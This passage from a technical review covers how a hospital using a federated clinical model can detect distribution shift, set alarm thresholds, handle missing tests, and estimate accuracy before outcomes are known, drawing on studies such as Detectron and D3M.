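The hazard $h(t_i\mid x)$ is the probability of the event in interval $i$ for a patient who has not had it before then. HazardDev keeps the sign of the differences, so a patient with an unusually low hazard gets a low score and looks familiar. It therefore measures high predicted risk, and a hospital with sicker patients would trigger it even if they all resembled patients in the training data.

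### Setting the threshold

The 5.99 limit is correct only for two normally distributed variables. For real data, the federation should set aside some patients from each hospital and use them neither to train the model nor to build the reference. Scores on the training patients are usually too low because the model and the reference were fitted to them.

Let $s_1,\dots,s_m$ be the scores of the $m$ patients set aside. A new patient with score $s$ gets a p-value of the same form as in a permutation test:

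$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{m+1}$$

H flags the patient if $p\le0.05$. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% on average if the new patient comes from the same distribution as the patients set aside. The scores don't have to follow a normal distribution. With $m=500$, the actual rate for any one threshold will usually be between 3% and 7%. The hospitals can combine histograms of their scores, so no individual score has to leave its hospital.

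H shouldn't set the threshold from its own patients. If it flags the highest 5% of its own scores, it will always flag 5%, even if all its patients are very unlike those in the training data.

An overall rate of 5% can also hide differences between training hospitals. If a small hospital contributes 10% of the patients set aside, and the score flags 14% of them but only 4% of everyone else, the average is still 5%. The federation can estimate the alarm rate to expect at a new hospital by leaving out each training hospital in turn, as it would for DIsoN, and measuring the share of the left-out patients whose scores exceed the threshold. If these shares range from 4% to 12%, an alarm rate of 9% at H is not unusual.

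An AUROC that sounds respectable can mean few useful alarms at such a threshold. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow normal distributions with equal spread, the share of unfamiliar patients that H catches at a 5% false alarm rate is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})-1.645\right)$$

At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients, the score catches 85% of unfamiliar patients if its AUROC is 0.97, 32% if it is 0.80 and 10% if it is 0.60. Suppose that 40 of hospital H's next 2,000 patients are unfamiliar and the AUROC is 0.80. H would catch about 13 of them and raise 98 false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more unfamiliar patients but also raise more false alarms, and how many H can accept depends on what it does after an alarm.

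### Missing tests

Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values in the features they used. H can't exclude these patients, and how it fills in the missing values can affect a patient's score more than any value it measured.

Suppose that 98% of the federation's patients had a CRP test, and that the model has a presence input, which is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. The variance of this input is $0.98\times0.02=0.0196$, so a patient without the test is seven standard deviations from the mean. If the input is uncorrelated with the others, it adds 49 to that patient's squared Mahalanobis distance. The 95% limit for 20 variables is 31.4, so H will flag every patient without the test, whatever their other values are, even if H doesn't order CRP routinely. If every training patient had the test, the variance is zero and H can't calculate the distance.

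Replacing a missing value with the mean can also cause alarms. In the earlier example, temperature and CRP have a correlation of 0.8. If a patient's temperature is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations above average and the missing CRP is set to its mean, the squared distance is $1.5^2/0.36=6.25$, above the limit of 5.99. This triggers an alarm because the filled-in CRP doesn't fit the raised temperature.

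H can avoid this by calculating the distance over only the variables it measured, using the matching parts of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and a threshold for that set of variables. The same patient then scores 2.25 against a threshold of 3.84. The federation can approximate the threshold by deleting the variables H didn't measure from the records it set aside and scoring those records again.

The pattern of testing can carry information, so H should not ignore it altogether. H can use two scores, one for the measured values and one for which tests staff ordered. If only the second is high, H should look at its ordering habits before concluding that its patients are unusual.

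### An unusual hospital made of ordinary patients

Even a good score with a sound threshold can pass nearly all the patients at a hospital that differs clearly from the federation. Suppose a model uses 20 independent, normally distributed variables, and H's patients average 0.3 standard deviations higher on each. With 500 patients, each difference is nearly seven standard errors from zero, and the best possible membership model would have an AUROC of 0.83. Yet a Mahalanobis threshold that flags 5% of the federation's patients flags only about 9% of H's. The shift is small compared with the ordinary variation between patients, and the score isn't tuned to the direction of the shift.

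Ulmer and colleagues saw this in real records. They chose patient groups by admission type, diagnosis and demographics, and counted the features that differed significantly from those of the remaining training patients. Some groups differed in many features, but the detectors reliably recognised only the newborns. Elective admissions in eICU, for example, were scattered among the other patients even though many of their average values differed.

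H can recover some of the group information by counting how many patients exceed the threshold. In the example, about 45 of 500 do when H would expect 25, a difference too large to be chance. But all 500 patients come from the shifted population, not just these 45. If the shift makes the predictions worse, reviewing only the 45 would miss most of the resulting errors.

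## When a detected shift does and does not harm predictions

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates three conclusions that staff could draw when a test raises an alarm at Hospital H. A shift is detectable if a test can distinguish H's data from the federation's, task-relevant if it changes the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a named measure of performance.

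### Where the model makes its mistakes

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm through the model's average loss. If $\ell(f(x),y)$ is the loss for a patient with inputs $x$, prediction $f(x)$ and outcome $y$, a shift is harmful when

$$R_H-R_F>\tau,\qquad R_H=\mathbb{E}_H[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

where $R_F$ is the same average in the federation and $\tau$ is the deterioration that H will accept. H has to choose both the loss and $\tau$.

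Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, rewrite this difference for a loss that is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right:

$$R_H-R_F=\mathbb{E}_F\big[(r(x,y)-1)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad r(x,y)=\frac{p_H(x,y)}{p_F(x,y)}$$

The ratio $r$ is how much more common a kind of patient is at H than in the federation. For patients the model gets right, the loss is zero, so $r$ has no effect. The error rate therefore changes only if the patients the model gets wrong are more or less common at H than in the federation.

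Suppose the model misclassifies 20% of patients over 75 and 5% of younger patients, and 30% of the federation's patients are over 75. Its overall error rate is then 9.5%. The error rate would be 12.5% at a hospital where 50% of patients are over 75, and 6.5% at a hospital where 10% are. The share of patients over 75 differs from the federation's by 20 percentage points at both hospitals, so with enough patients a comparison of ages would detect a shift at both, even though the model makes fewer errors at the second hospital than in the federation.

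Nguyen and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 14 datasets and found many alarms for harmless shifts. The models were prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which make predictions for a new table of data without further training. In a dataset on hospital readmission of people with diabetes, accuracy was 2.3 points higher on the shifted patients. Detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) still raised an alarm in every trial. The researchers' own detector, designed to ignore harmless shifts, raised one in at least 92% of trials.

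Whether a shift harms predictions depends on its cause as well as its size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the data pipeline. If CRP values at H are low because patients are less ill, the model's lower risk predictions may be correct, but if the values are low because of a mapping error, those predictions are wrong.

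### Changing the representation but not the predictions

Badea and colleagues showed that a detectable shift can have no effect on predictions. They ran two public neural networks for chest radiographs, one trained on the CheXpert collection and the other on MIMIC-CXR, without further training on images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. They measured performance on five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

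Each network turns an image into a representation $h$ of 1,024 numbers. Its final layer then computes the logits, the raw outputs that the network converts into probabilities:

$$z=Wh+b$$

The final layer combines many features into a few outputs, so some changes to the features don't change the outputs. For example, in a network with two features and one logit, $z=h_1+h_2$, an image with features (3, 4) has a logit of 7. Adding (1, −1) gives (4, 3), and the logit is still 7.

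For any direction $v$, the part that the final layer ignores is

$$v_{\text{null}}=v-W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}Wv$$

where $+$ marks a generalised inverse. The subtracted term is the part of $v$ that can change the logits. In the small example, $v=(2,0)$ has a subtracted part of (1, 1), which leaves (1, −1). The real networks have 18 outputs, but seven of them are practically switched off. The final layer therefore responds to 11 independent directions and ignores the other 1,013.

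Badea and colleagues took the direction in which the reference images varied most, removed the part that could affect any output, and added the rest to every image's representation. They did this at three sizes in both networks, making six changes in total. No output moved by more than about $4\times10^{-14}$, which is rounding error, and the Brier score was effectively unchanged. MMD flagged all six changes when computed on a 64-number summary of the representation, but none when computed on the five logits.

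The logit test detected no shift, as the algebra guarantees. The representation test did detect a shift, which is more informative because the changes were not implausibly large. Measured by MMD, they ranked between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the ordinary image changes in the same study. Badea and colleagues added this version of the experiment after their main analysis. Their planned version protected only the five outputs they studied.

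Monitoring the representation can also miss changes that matter. Badea and colleagues repeated the work with two other networks and made the smallest change to the features that would add the same constant to all five logits. The representation test flagged none of these six changes, but the logit test flagged the four larger ones, all of which worsened the Brier score. H can't assume that the test that seems more sensitive catches everything the other would.

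### Which signals predicted worse performance

In their main experiment, Badea and colleagues altered images in ten ways, such as changing the brightness, adding blur or noise, rotating the image and covering its centre. They used three strengths of each change and two networks, which gave 60 combinations. Each test compared 200 unaltered reference images with 200 altered ones. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of the combinations and the logit test in 52%. Without alteration, each test raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 comparisons per network, so ordinary false alarms don't explain these rates.

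For the typical alteration, about 87% of the squared movement in the features was in directions that could not affect the five logits. But the other 13% was more than 25 times the share expected from movement in a random direction. Altering an image tends to affect the predictions, even though most of the change that the representation test measures has no effect on them.

Badea and colleagues then asked which signals could predict how much performance would worsen. For each signal, they modeled how it related to the rise in Brier score, using nine kinds of alteration in one network, then predicted the rise for the tenth kind in the other network. The simplest baseline always guessed the average rise from the training cases. Its typical error was 0.0148, large compared with the Brier score of 0.056 on unaltered images. Predictions from the best signal, the change in mean predicted probability,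 had a typical error of 0.0068.

The table shows each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better than guessing the average.

| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, change in mean | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| Representation, MMD | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| Logits, change in mean | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Probabilities, change in mean | 0.46 | 1.63 |
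| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.59 |

For the Brier score, the change in mean logit, the change in mean probability, and MMD on the probabilities all beat both planned baselines after correction for multiple comparisons, but neither representation signal did. For AUROC, MMD on the representation came first, while the change in mean probability, the best signal for the Brier score, came last, well behind the baseline. Badea and colleagues ran no significance tests on the AUROC results, and the three MMD signals are too close to rank, but the poor result for the change in mean probability is much harder to dismiss.

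A change that raises every patient's log odds by the same amount shifts the mean probability and usually the Brier score, but doesn't change the order of the patients. The mean probability and the Brier score are also calculated from the same probabilities, so they agree partly by construction.

The best-performing signal, the change in mean predicted risk, is risky to use at an outside hospital. The experiment altered the images but kept the same patients and diseases, so the mean predicted risk should not have changed. If pneumonia is twice as common at H, the mean predicted risk should rise, and a rule learned from altered images would count some of that rise as error.

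Both networks also fell short of the minimum average AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had required on the NIH images, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. Their plan didn't cover this case, so they kept both networks and narrowed their claims. Poor performance doesn't affect the algebra of the ignored directions, but it could well affect the ranking of the signals.

The two other networks scored 0.765 and 0.772. On these networks, the representation test raised an alarm in 57 of 60 combinations and the logit test in 36, and changes in ignored directions again set off only the representation test. The change in mean probability again predicted the Brier score best, but this time the representation signals also predicted it better than the average guess did. However, Badea and colleagues had trained these networks' final layers on NIH images, so this part no longer resembles using a model at an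 outside hospital. They did not change the mix of patients or test a real difference between scanners in either part.

### Real drift during the COVID-19 pandemic

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied a real change, using 239,235 chest radiographs taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. When COVID-19 arrived, an uncommon pattern of lung damage became common, and people with other illnesses came to hospital less often. Kore and colleagues compared batches of 500 images from different months, using MMD on image features combined with the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings.

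The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same throughout. Kore and colleagues conclude that stable performance is poor evidence that the data haven't changed. For H, it is just as useful to know that a change obvious to any radiologist can occur without noticeably reducing average AUROC.

That average could still have masked harm to predictions. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to identify it did not lower the classifier's score. Software extracted the labels used for scoring from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote those reports. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of images from one hospital site, performance measures averaged over all findings changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual findings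 changed more.

The test's sensitivity also depended on which kind of patient became more common. With 4,000 images in each group, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in men, even at 50%, the largest increase tested.

Kore and colleagues also describe how a routine accuracy check can miss harm caused by a shift. In their example, a hospital reviews 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, and finds that 7 of the men's and 2 of the women's are false. The overall rate is 9%, below the hospital's limit of 10%. If the hospital's population becomes 90% female and it keeps reviewing the same mix, it will still find 9%, although the true rate across all alerts is now about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from its own counts.) Detecting the shift would at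 least show the hospital that its review sample is out of date.

### Identical inputs, different death rates

Predictions can also get worse without any detectable shift. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital and sorts patients into two risk groups. A training hospital and Hospital H each treat 1,000 patients, and the recorded inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals.

| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Deaths at the training hospital | Deaths at H |
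|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 16 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 |

The model predicts 36 deaths at both hospitals. That is correct at the training hospital, but 56 patients die at H. If H offers closer monitoring to patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, nobody in the second group will receive it, although their real risk is 20%.

With this shift, AUROC improves from 0.68 to 0.77 because more of H's deaths fall in the group that the model ranks higher. The Brier score worsens from 0.034 to 0.050, but it would have reached 0.048 even if every predicted risk were correct, because deaths are more common. Calibration shows the problem most directly, since the model predicts half the true risk for one group. If good treatment had instead cut deaths in that group to 1%, AUROC would have fallen to 0.45, which is worse than chance, even though the inputs were the same.

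No method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect either change. The model calculates its outputs from the inputs, so if the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, the outputs do too. The same is true of any score or test statistic that H calculates from them. For a batch $X$ of any size,

$$P_H\big(\text{alarm}(X,f(X))\big)=P_F\big(\text{alarm}(X,f(X))\big)=\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise an alarm at H 5% of the time, whether H tests 200 patients or two million. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank shares, where no combination of the model's scores beats chance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the images stay the same.

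The doubled death rate is much easier to detect with outcome data. By the usual normal approximation, H would need to follow only about 70 patients from the higher-risk group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

### Does concept shift leave traces in the inputs?

One argument for monitoring inputs is that real hospitals rarely have identical inputs. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), detectors that work without outcomes assume that the inputs often change at the same time as their relation to the outcome. This assumption is plausible at H, where early antibiotics lower CRP values and also change what a given value means. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes a method for tracking changes in $P(y\mid x)$ indirectly, without outcomes.

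Whether a concept shift leaves a trace in the inputs depends on its cause. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequency of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Frailty could be such a variable in the example above. Suppose that in the higher-risk group 30% of frail patients die and 5% of the others do. If 20% of the group are frail at the training hospital and 60% at H, the death rates are 10% and 20%. H's inputs will also differ if frail patients tend to be older or to have abnormal blood tests, but not if nothing in the record is related to frailty. The number of free intensive-care beds, which affected the model for hospitalised children, is even less likely to show in a patient's record.

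Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on artificial concept shifts by swapping the outcome labels in ten datasets and leaving the inputs alone. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. In nine datasets, the detector's AUROC for telling shifted batches from ordinary ones stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. In the tenth, which concerns forest types, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs.

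This confirms that the detector responds only to changes in the inputs. It doesn't show how often real concept shifts leave traces in the inputs, because the researchers built their shifts to leave none. The Boston hospital records give the reply some support, since mortality models became less accurate when the records changed, but the new diagnosis codes may themselves have made the models less accurate.

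A shift can also change the inputs too little to be detected easily. Nguyen and colleagues changed how often each outcome occurred in the same ten datasets, which should alter the inputs whenever patients with different outcomes have different input data. Their detector found the change easily in seven datasets. In the diabetes data it had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.55 when there was no shift, because the patients who returned to hospital had similar input data to those who didn't.

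Even a clear shift in the inputs doesn't show whether their relationship to the outcome has changed (concept shift). Suppose C-reactive protein (CRP) is lower at two outside hospitals than in the federation, by the same amount at each. At one, patients arrive earlier in their illness, and the model's predicted risks are correct. At the other, early antibiotics have lowered CRP, and the predicted risks are too low. The input distributions at the two hospitals can be identical, so any test that uses only the inputs will give the same result at both.

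The reply is weaker still because group tests raise alarms at most hospitals anyway. Suppose that 30% of outside hospitals have a serious concept shift, and that a test raises an alarm at 95% of these and at 90% of the rest. After an alarm, the probability of a serious concept shift is

$$\frac{0.30\times0.95}{0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.90}=31\%$$

so the alarm has raised it by one percentage point. If the test stays silent, the probability falls to 18%, which is some reassurance but hardly enough to switch the model on. To do better, H would need to know which changes in the inputs tend to accompany concept shift, and the federation can learn that only from hospitals that have recorded outcomes.

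## Estimating accuracy at the new hospital before outcomes are known

The federation's member hospitals have recorded outcomes, so before releasing the model, the federation can use them to measure how well it works at a hospital that did not help train it. From these measurements, the federation can calculate a plausible range for the model's accuracy at the next hospital. Hospital H can then examine its own patients, whose outcomes it doesn't yet know, for signs that the model's accuracy there will be near the bottom of that range or outside it.

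### Leaving out each hospital in turn

In leave-one-hospital-out evaluation, the federation trains the model on data from every hospital except one, tests it on data from the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. A federation of eight needs eight training runs in addition to the one for the final model. The left-out hospital tests the model on its own computers and sends back only the AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and their standard errors.

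The left-out hospital must have no influence on the model. If developers used its data to choose the input variables or the number of training rounds, the estimated accuracy will be too high. There is also a smaller error in the opposite direction, because each test model trains on one hospital fewer than the released model. The left-out hospital should also prepare its data exactly as H will have to, for example by standardising with the federation's means if H will receive them.

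Measuring AUROC alone would miss much of the variation between hospitals. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, tested all 20 pairings of a training hospital with a different test hospital in Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from several hospitals. Average AUROC varied little between test hospitals (standard deviation 0.008), so the models ranked slides about equally well at each one. The average calibration error, which is the typical gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates, varied more (standard deviation 0.043), so the models' probabilities were much less reliable at some hospitals than at others.

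### A prediction interval for the next hospital

Suppose that hospital $k$ has a true AUROC of $\theta_k$, and that the federation's estimate $\hat\theta_k$ has a standard error of $s_k$ because the hospital has a limited number of patients. A random-effects model treats the true values as draws from a population of hospitals:

$$\hat\theta_k\sim\mathcal N(\theta_k,s_k^2),\qquad \theta_k\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

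Here $\mu$ is the average AUROC over that population and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between hospitals. The eight estimates vary by more than $\tau$, since they also contain sampling error, and standard software for meta-analysis separates the two. The estimated average gives more weight to hospitals with precise results:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_k w_k\hat\theta_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{s_k^2+\hat\tau^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k}}$$

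The 95% prediction interval for the true AUROC at the next hospital is

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

where $t_{K-2}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $K-2$ degrees of freedom. For eight hospitals it is 2.447. With an average AUROC of 0.80, a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.012, the interval is

$$0.80\pm2.447\sqrt{0.03^2+0.012^2}=0.80\pm0.079$$

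or about 0.72 to 0.88. These figures would fit hospitals with roughly 3,000 patients each, of whom 300 have the outcome.

The confidence interval for the average is much narrower, about 0.78 to 0.82, but it describes the average over many hospitals, and H is only one. Recruiting more hospitals would help only a little, because the prediction interval would still run from 0.74 to 0.86 even if the federation knew $\mu$ and $\tau$ exactly. With five hospitals and the same variation between them, it would run from 0.69 to 0.91.

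H can also use the formula to calculate the chance that the model's AUROC will be too low. If H needs at least 0.75, that chance is about 9%. This figure is rough because eight hospitals are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. Even with no sampling error within hospitals, the data would be compatible with a $\tau$ between 0.02 and 0.06.

The federation should repeat the calculation for calibration, where the result may be more worrying. If the calibration intercept averages 0 over eight hospitals, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.15, the prediction interval is about −1.05 to 1.05. A predicted risk of 20% at the next hospital could then correspond to a real risk from 8% to 42%.

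### Hospitals that the interval does not cover

The interval applies to H only if H could just as well have been one of the training hospitals. Trottet, Doenz and colleagues (2026) came close to meeting this condition in *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings*. They trained models on 30 health facilities in Tanzania and Rwanda and tested them on 18 others, chosen at random. All the facilities used the same decision-support software for sick children. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when a model finds cases without flagging many healthy patients. Their federated model had an average AUPRC of 0.80 at the outside facilities, compared with 0.77 for a conventional federated network. Both federated models did better there than a model trained on pooled records.

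Even these conditions did not quite match a random draw, since the training facilities had at most 500 patients each. They were also unusually favourable, because the diagnoses came from the software's own decision rules. The same findings would therefore lead to much the same diagnosis at every facility, which leaves little room for concept shift.

*Federated Learning towards the unknown* (Cacciatore, Di Cosmo and colleagues, 2025) used records from 20 Italian diabetes centres and trained on the five with the best data. Each of the five had more than 1,000 patients, at least 800 of them with diabetic retinopathy, a retinopathy rate of at least 25% and less than 65% missing values. The remaining 15 were the outside centres.

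The federated model's AUROC was between 74.1% and 76.7% at the five training centres. The formula above gives a prediction interval of about 71.5% to 79.1% from these results. Three of the 15 outside centres fell within it, and the other 12 fell below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had trained on other patients from the same five centres. But leaving out each centre in turn could not have solved the problem, because none of the five resembled a small centre with mostly missing data.

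The new hospital should ask the federation how it chose its members. If the hospital would not have met the entry criteria, or if it defines the outcome differently, the interval for the model's estimated accuracy there is probably too optimistic.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

The new hospital can run the model on its own patients and try to estimate the model's accuracy from its predictions. All such estimates need assumptions, and none can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

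The simplest estimate is the average confidence. If the model predicts the more probable outcome for each of $m$ patients, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(\hat p_i,\,1-\hat p_i)$$

This is correct if the predicted risks are calibrated at H. Under the same assumption, H can estimate AUROC from the predicted risks alone:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_j)\,\mathbf 1[\hat p_i>\hat p_j]}{\sum_{i\ne j}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_j)}$$

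Each pair of patients counts in proportion to the probability that patient $i$ has the outcome and patient $j$ doesn't. Tied pairs count as half.

In the earlier example with two risk groups, this formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 at both hospitals, but the real figure at H was 0.77 if deaths in the higher-risk group had risen and 0.45 if they had fallen. The formula can't be used to check whether the predicted risks are right at H, because it assumes that they are. However, if H's patients all have similar risks, even a perfect model will have trouble ranking them, and the formula shows how low an AUROC H should expect for that reason alone.

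Average thresholded confidence, the method of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), doesn't need calibrated probabilities. The federation uses patients with known outcomes to find a confidence threshold $t$ such that the share of patients below it equals the model's error rate:

$$P_F(\text{confidence}<t)=P_F(\text{prediction wrong})$$

H then estimates its error rate as the share of its own patients for whom the model's confidence is below $t$. Suppose the model is wrong for 10% of the federation's patients and its confidence is below 65% for the same share of patients, so $t$ is 65%. If the model's confidence is below 65% for 18% of H's patients, the estimated accuracy at H is 82%.

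Some patients above the threshold will have wrong predictions, and some below it will have correct ones. The federation chooses $t$ so that these two groups are equal in size. The estimate is right at H only if they are also equal there. They won't be if the model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions about unfamiliar patients, as the surgical model did when it reported graspers with 94% confidence in operations on pigs. Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare outcomes, because a model that never predicts pneumonia is 90% accurate where 10% of patients have it.

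Ranking several models may be easier than estimating the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models in three transfers between hospitals without using outcomes from the new hospital. At best, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which for six models means that only one pair of neighbours was swapped. Such a ranking would help H if it had to choose between the federated model and a commercial one, but the top model in a correct ranking could still be unusable.

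### Reweighting the federation's errors

Under covariate shift, the federation can estimate H's error rate from its own patients by giving more weight to those who resemble H's. With $w(x)=p_H(x)/p_F(x)$,

$$R_H=\mathbb E_F[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]$$

In the earlier example, patients over 75 made up 30% of the federation's patients and 50% of the new hospital's. The weights are therefore $50/30=1.67$ for older patients and $50/70=0.71$ for younger ones. The weighted error rate is $0.3\times1.67\times20\%+0.7\times0.71\times5\%=12.5\%$, which matches the error rate at the new hospital.

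With many variables, the weights come from a membership model. If $g(x)$ is the estimated probability that a patient belongs to H, then

$$w(x)=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\times\frac{n_F}{n_H}$$

where $n_F$ and $n_H$ are the numbers of patients used to fit it. H can send the fitted membership model to the training hospitals. Each hospital then returns the sum of its weights and the sum of its weighted errors.

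Large weights make the estimate unstable because a few patients then determine the result. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures this. For normally distributed variables with the same covariance at both places, it is roughly $n_F e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two averages. When the best membership model has an AUROC of 0.83, the effective sample size is about 17% of the federation's patients. At an AUROC of 0.94, it is fewer than 350 patients for a federation of 50,000. Weighting is thus most precise when the new hospital is similar to the federation, which is also when it is least needed. It can't help with kinds of patient the federation never treated.

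Missing outcomes in the federation can also make the accuracy estimate wrong. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used eICU, an American intensive-care database, to estimate how a model trained at one hospital would perform at three others. The outcome was a laboratory result, so it existed only for patients whose clinicians had ordered the test. When the hospitals differed and testing was selective, correcting for only one of these problems could misrepresent the model's performance. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so the real data couldn't show which estimate was right.

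Ignoring a shift also makes the estimate look more certain than it is. In simulations in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), AUROC estimates that ignored the shift were substantially biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true value far too often.

Once H has outcomes for a few patients, it can correct these estimates. Prediction-powered inference averages the estimated error over all patients, then adds the average difference (the real error minus the estimated error) among patients with known outcomes. If the estimated error is 12% over 2,000 patients, but the real error is four points higher than the estimate for the 100 with known outcomes, the corrected figure is 16%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to AUROC and to true and false positive rates under covariate shift. It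 demonstrates the method on simulated data and wine ratings, so its value with a few dozen hospital patients is still unclear.

### How easily retrained models disagree

Another approach checks whether the training data determine the model's predictions for H's patients. If they do, it should be hard to train a second model that fits the training data equally well but makes different predictions at H. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced a test based on this idea, called Detectron.

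Suppose H has $m$ patients and the original model $f$ gives each a yes/no prediction. Detectron trains a new model $g$, of the same type, to be right about the training patients and to contradict $f$ about H's patients:

$$\sum_{\text{training}}\ell(g(x),y)+\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{\text{Hospital H}}\ell(g(x),1-f(x))$$

With a weight of $1/(m+1)$, contradicting $f$ on all $m$ patients counts for less than classifying one more training patient correctly. Training stops if accuracy on other patients from the training distribution falls by more than 5%.

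Detectron then sets aside the patients on whom $g$ disagrees with $f$ and trains another model to disagree on the rest, up to a total of five models. The test statistic is the share of H's patients on whom at least one new model disagrees with $f$. To find out how much disagreement is normal, the analyst repeats the procedure 100 times with $m$ unseen patients from the training distribution. The test raises an alarm if the disagreement on H's patients exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs.

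A second version averages the probabilities from all the models for each patient. When the models disagree, the average is close to an even split. This version uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether these uncertain averages are more common at H.

Ginsberg and colleagues compared both versions with older tests on heart-disease records from several countries and on Camelyon17 slides. The table shows the share of shifted batches each test detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

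| Test | Heart disease, 10 patients | 20 | 50 | Slides, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, averaged probabilities | 45% | 88% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% | 97% | 100% | 96% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 51% | 98% | 11% | 59% | 59% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on outputs | 13% | 22% | 46% | 16% | 38% | 87% |

Detectron's advantage is greatest for very small batches. On the heart-disease data, the classifier test matched Detectron at about 40 patients, and several other tests did so at 100. H could use Detectron in its first days with the model, when it has too few patients for other group tests.

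These results don't show that Detectron can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues used three datasets, all with shifts known to make the model less accurate, so they couldn't count false alarms on harmless shifts. Detectron also doesn't estimate accuracy when it raises an alarm.

Detectron is hard for an outside hospital to use because it trains on the training records and H's patients together, so H would have to take part in several federated training runs for every batch it wanted to check. The method may also miss harmful shifts when the model is too simple, as Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge. A logistic regression with four inputs has so few parameters that it can hardly change its predictions for H's patients without also changing them for the training patients. Detectron would therefore rarely raise an alarm for such a model, however badly it performed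 at H.

For outcomes with more than two classes, *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies a flaw in the formula Detectron uses to make models disagree, and proposes a replacement. The two formulas are equivalent for yes/no outcomes, so the flaw doesn't affect the pneumonia model.

### Disagreement tests that need no training records

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed the need for training records. In their method, D3M, the last layer of the network has a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single fixed output. H draws $K$ sets of random predictions $\hat y^{(k)}$ from this distribution and compares each with the model's usual predictions $\bar y$. It keeps the highest rate of disagreement:

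$$\phi=\max_{k}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\left[\hat y_i^{(k)}\neq\bar y_i\right]$$

The federation calculates $\phi$ for many batches of its own held-out patients and releases the results with the model. H raises an alarm if its own $\phi$ is unusually high compared with those results. This suits an outside hospital well, but the federation has to build the special layer into the model from the start.

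D3M was also tested more fairly for false alarms, on records from general internal medicine. A model trained on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients, its accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and all the other methods raised an alarm.

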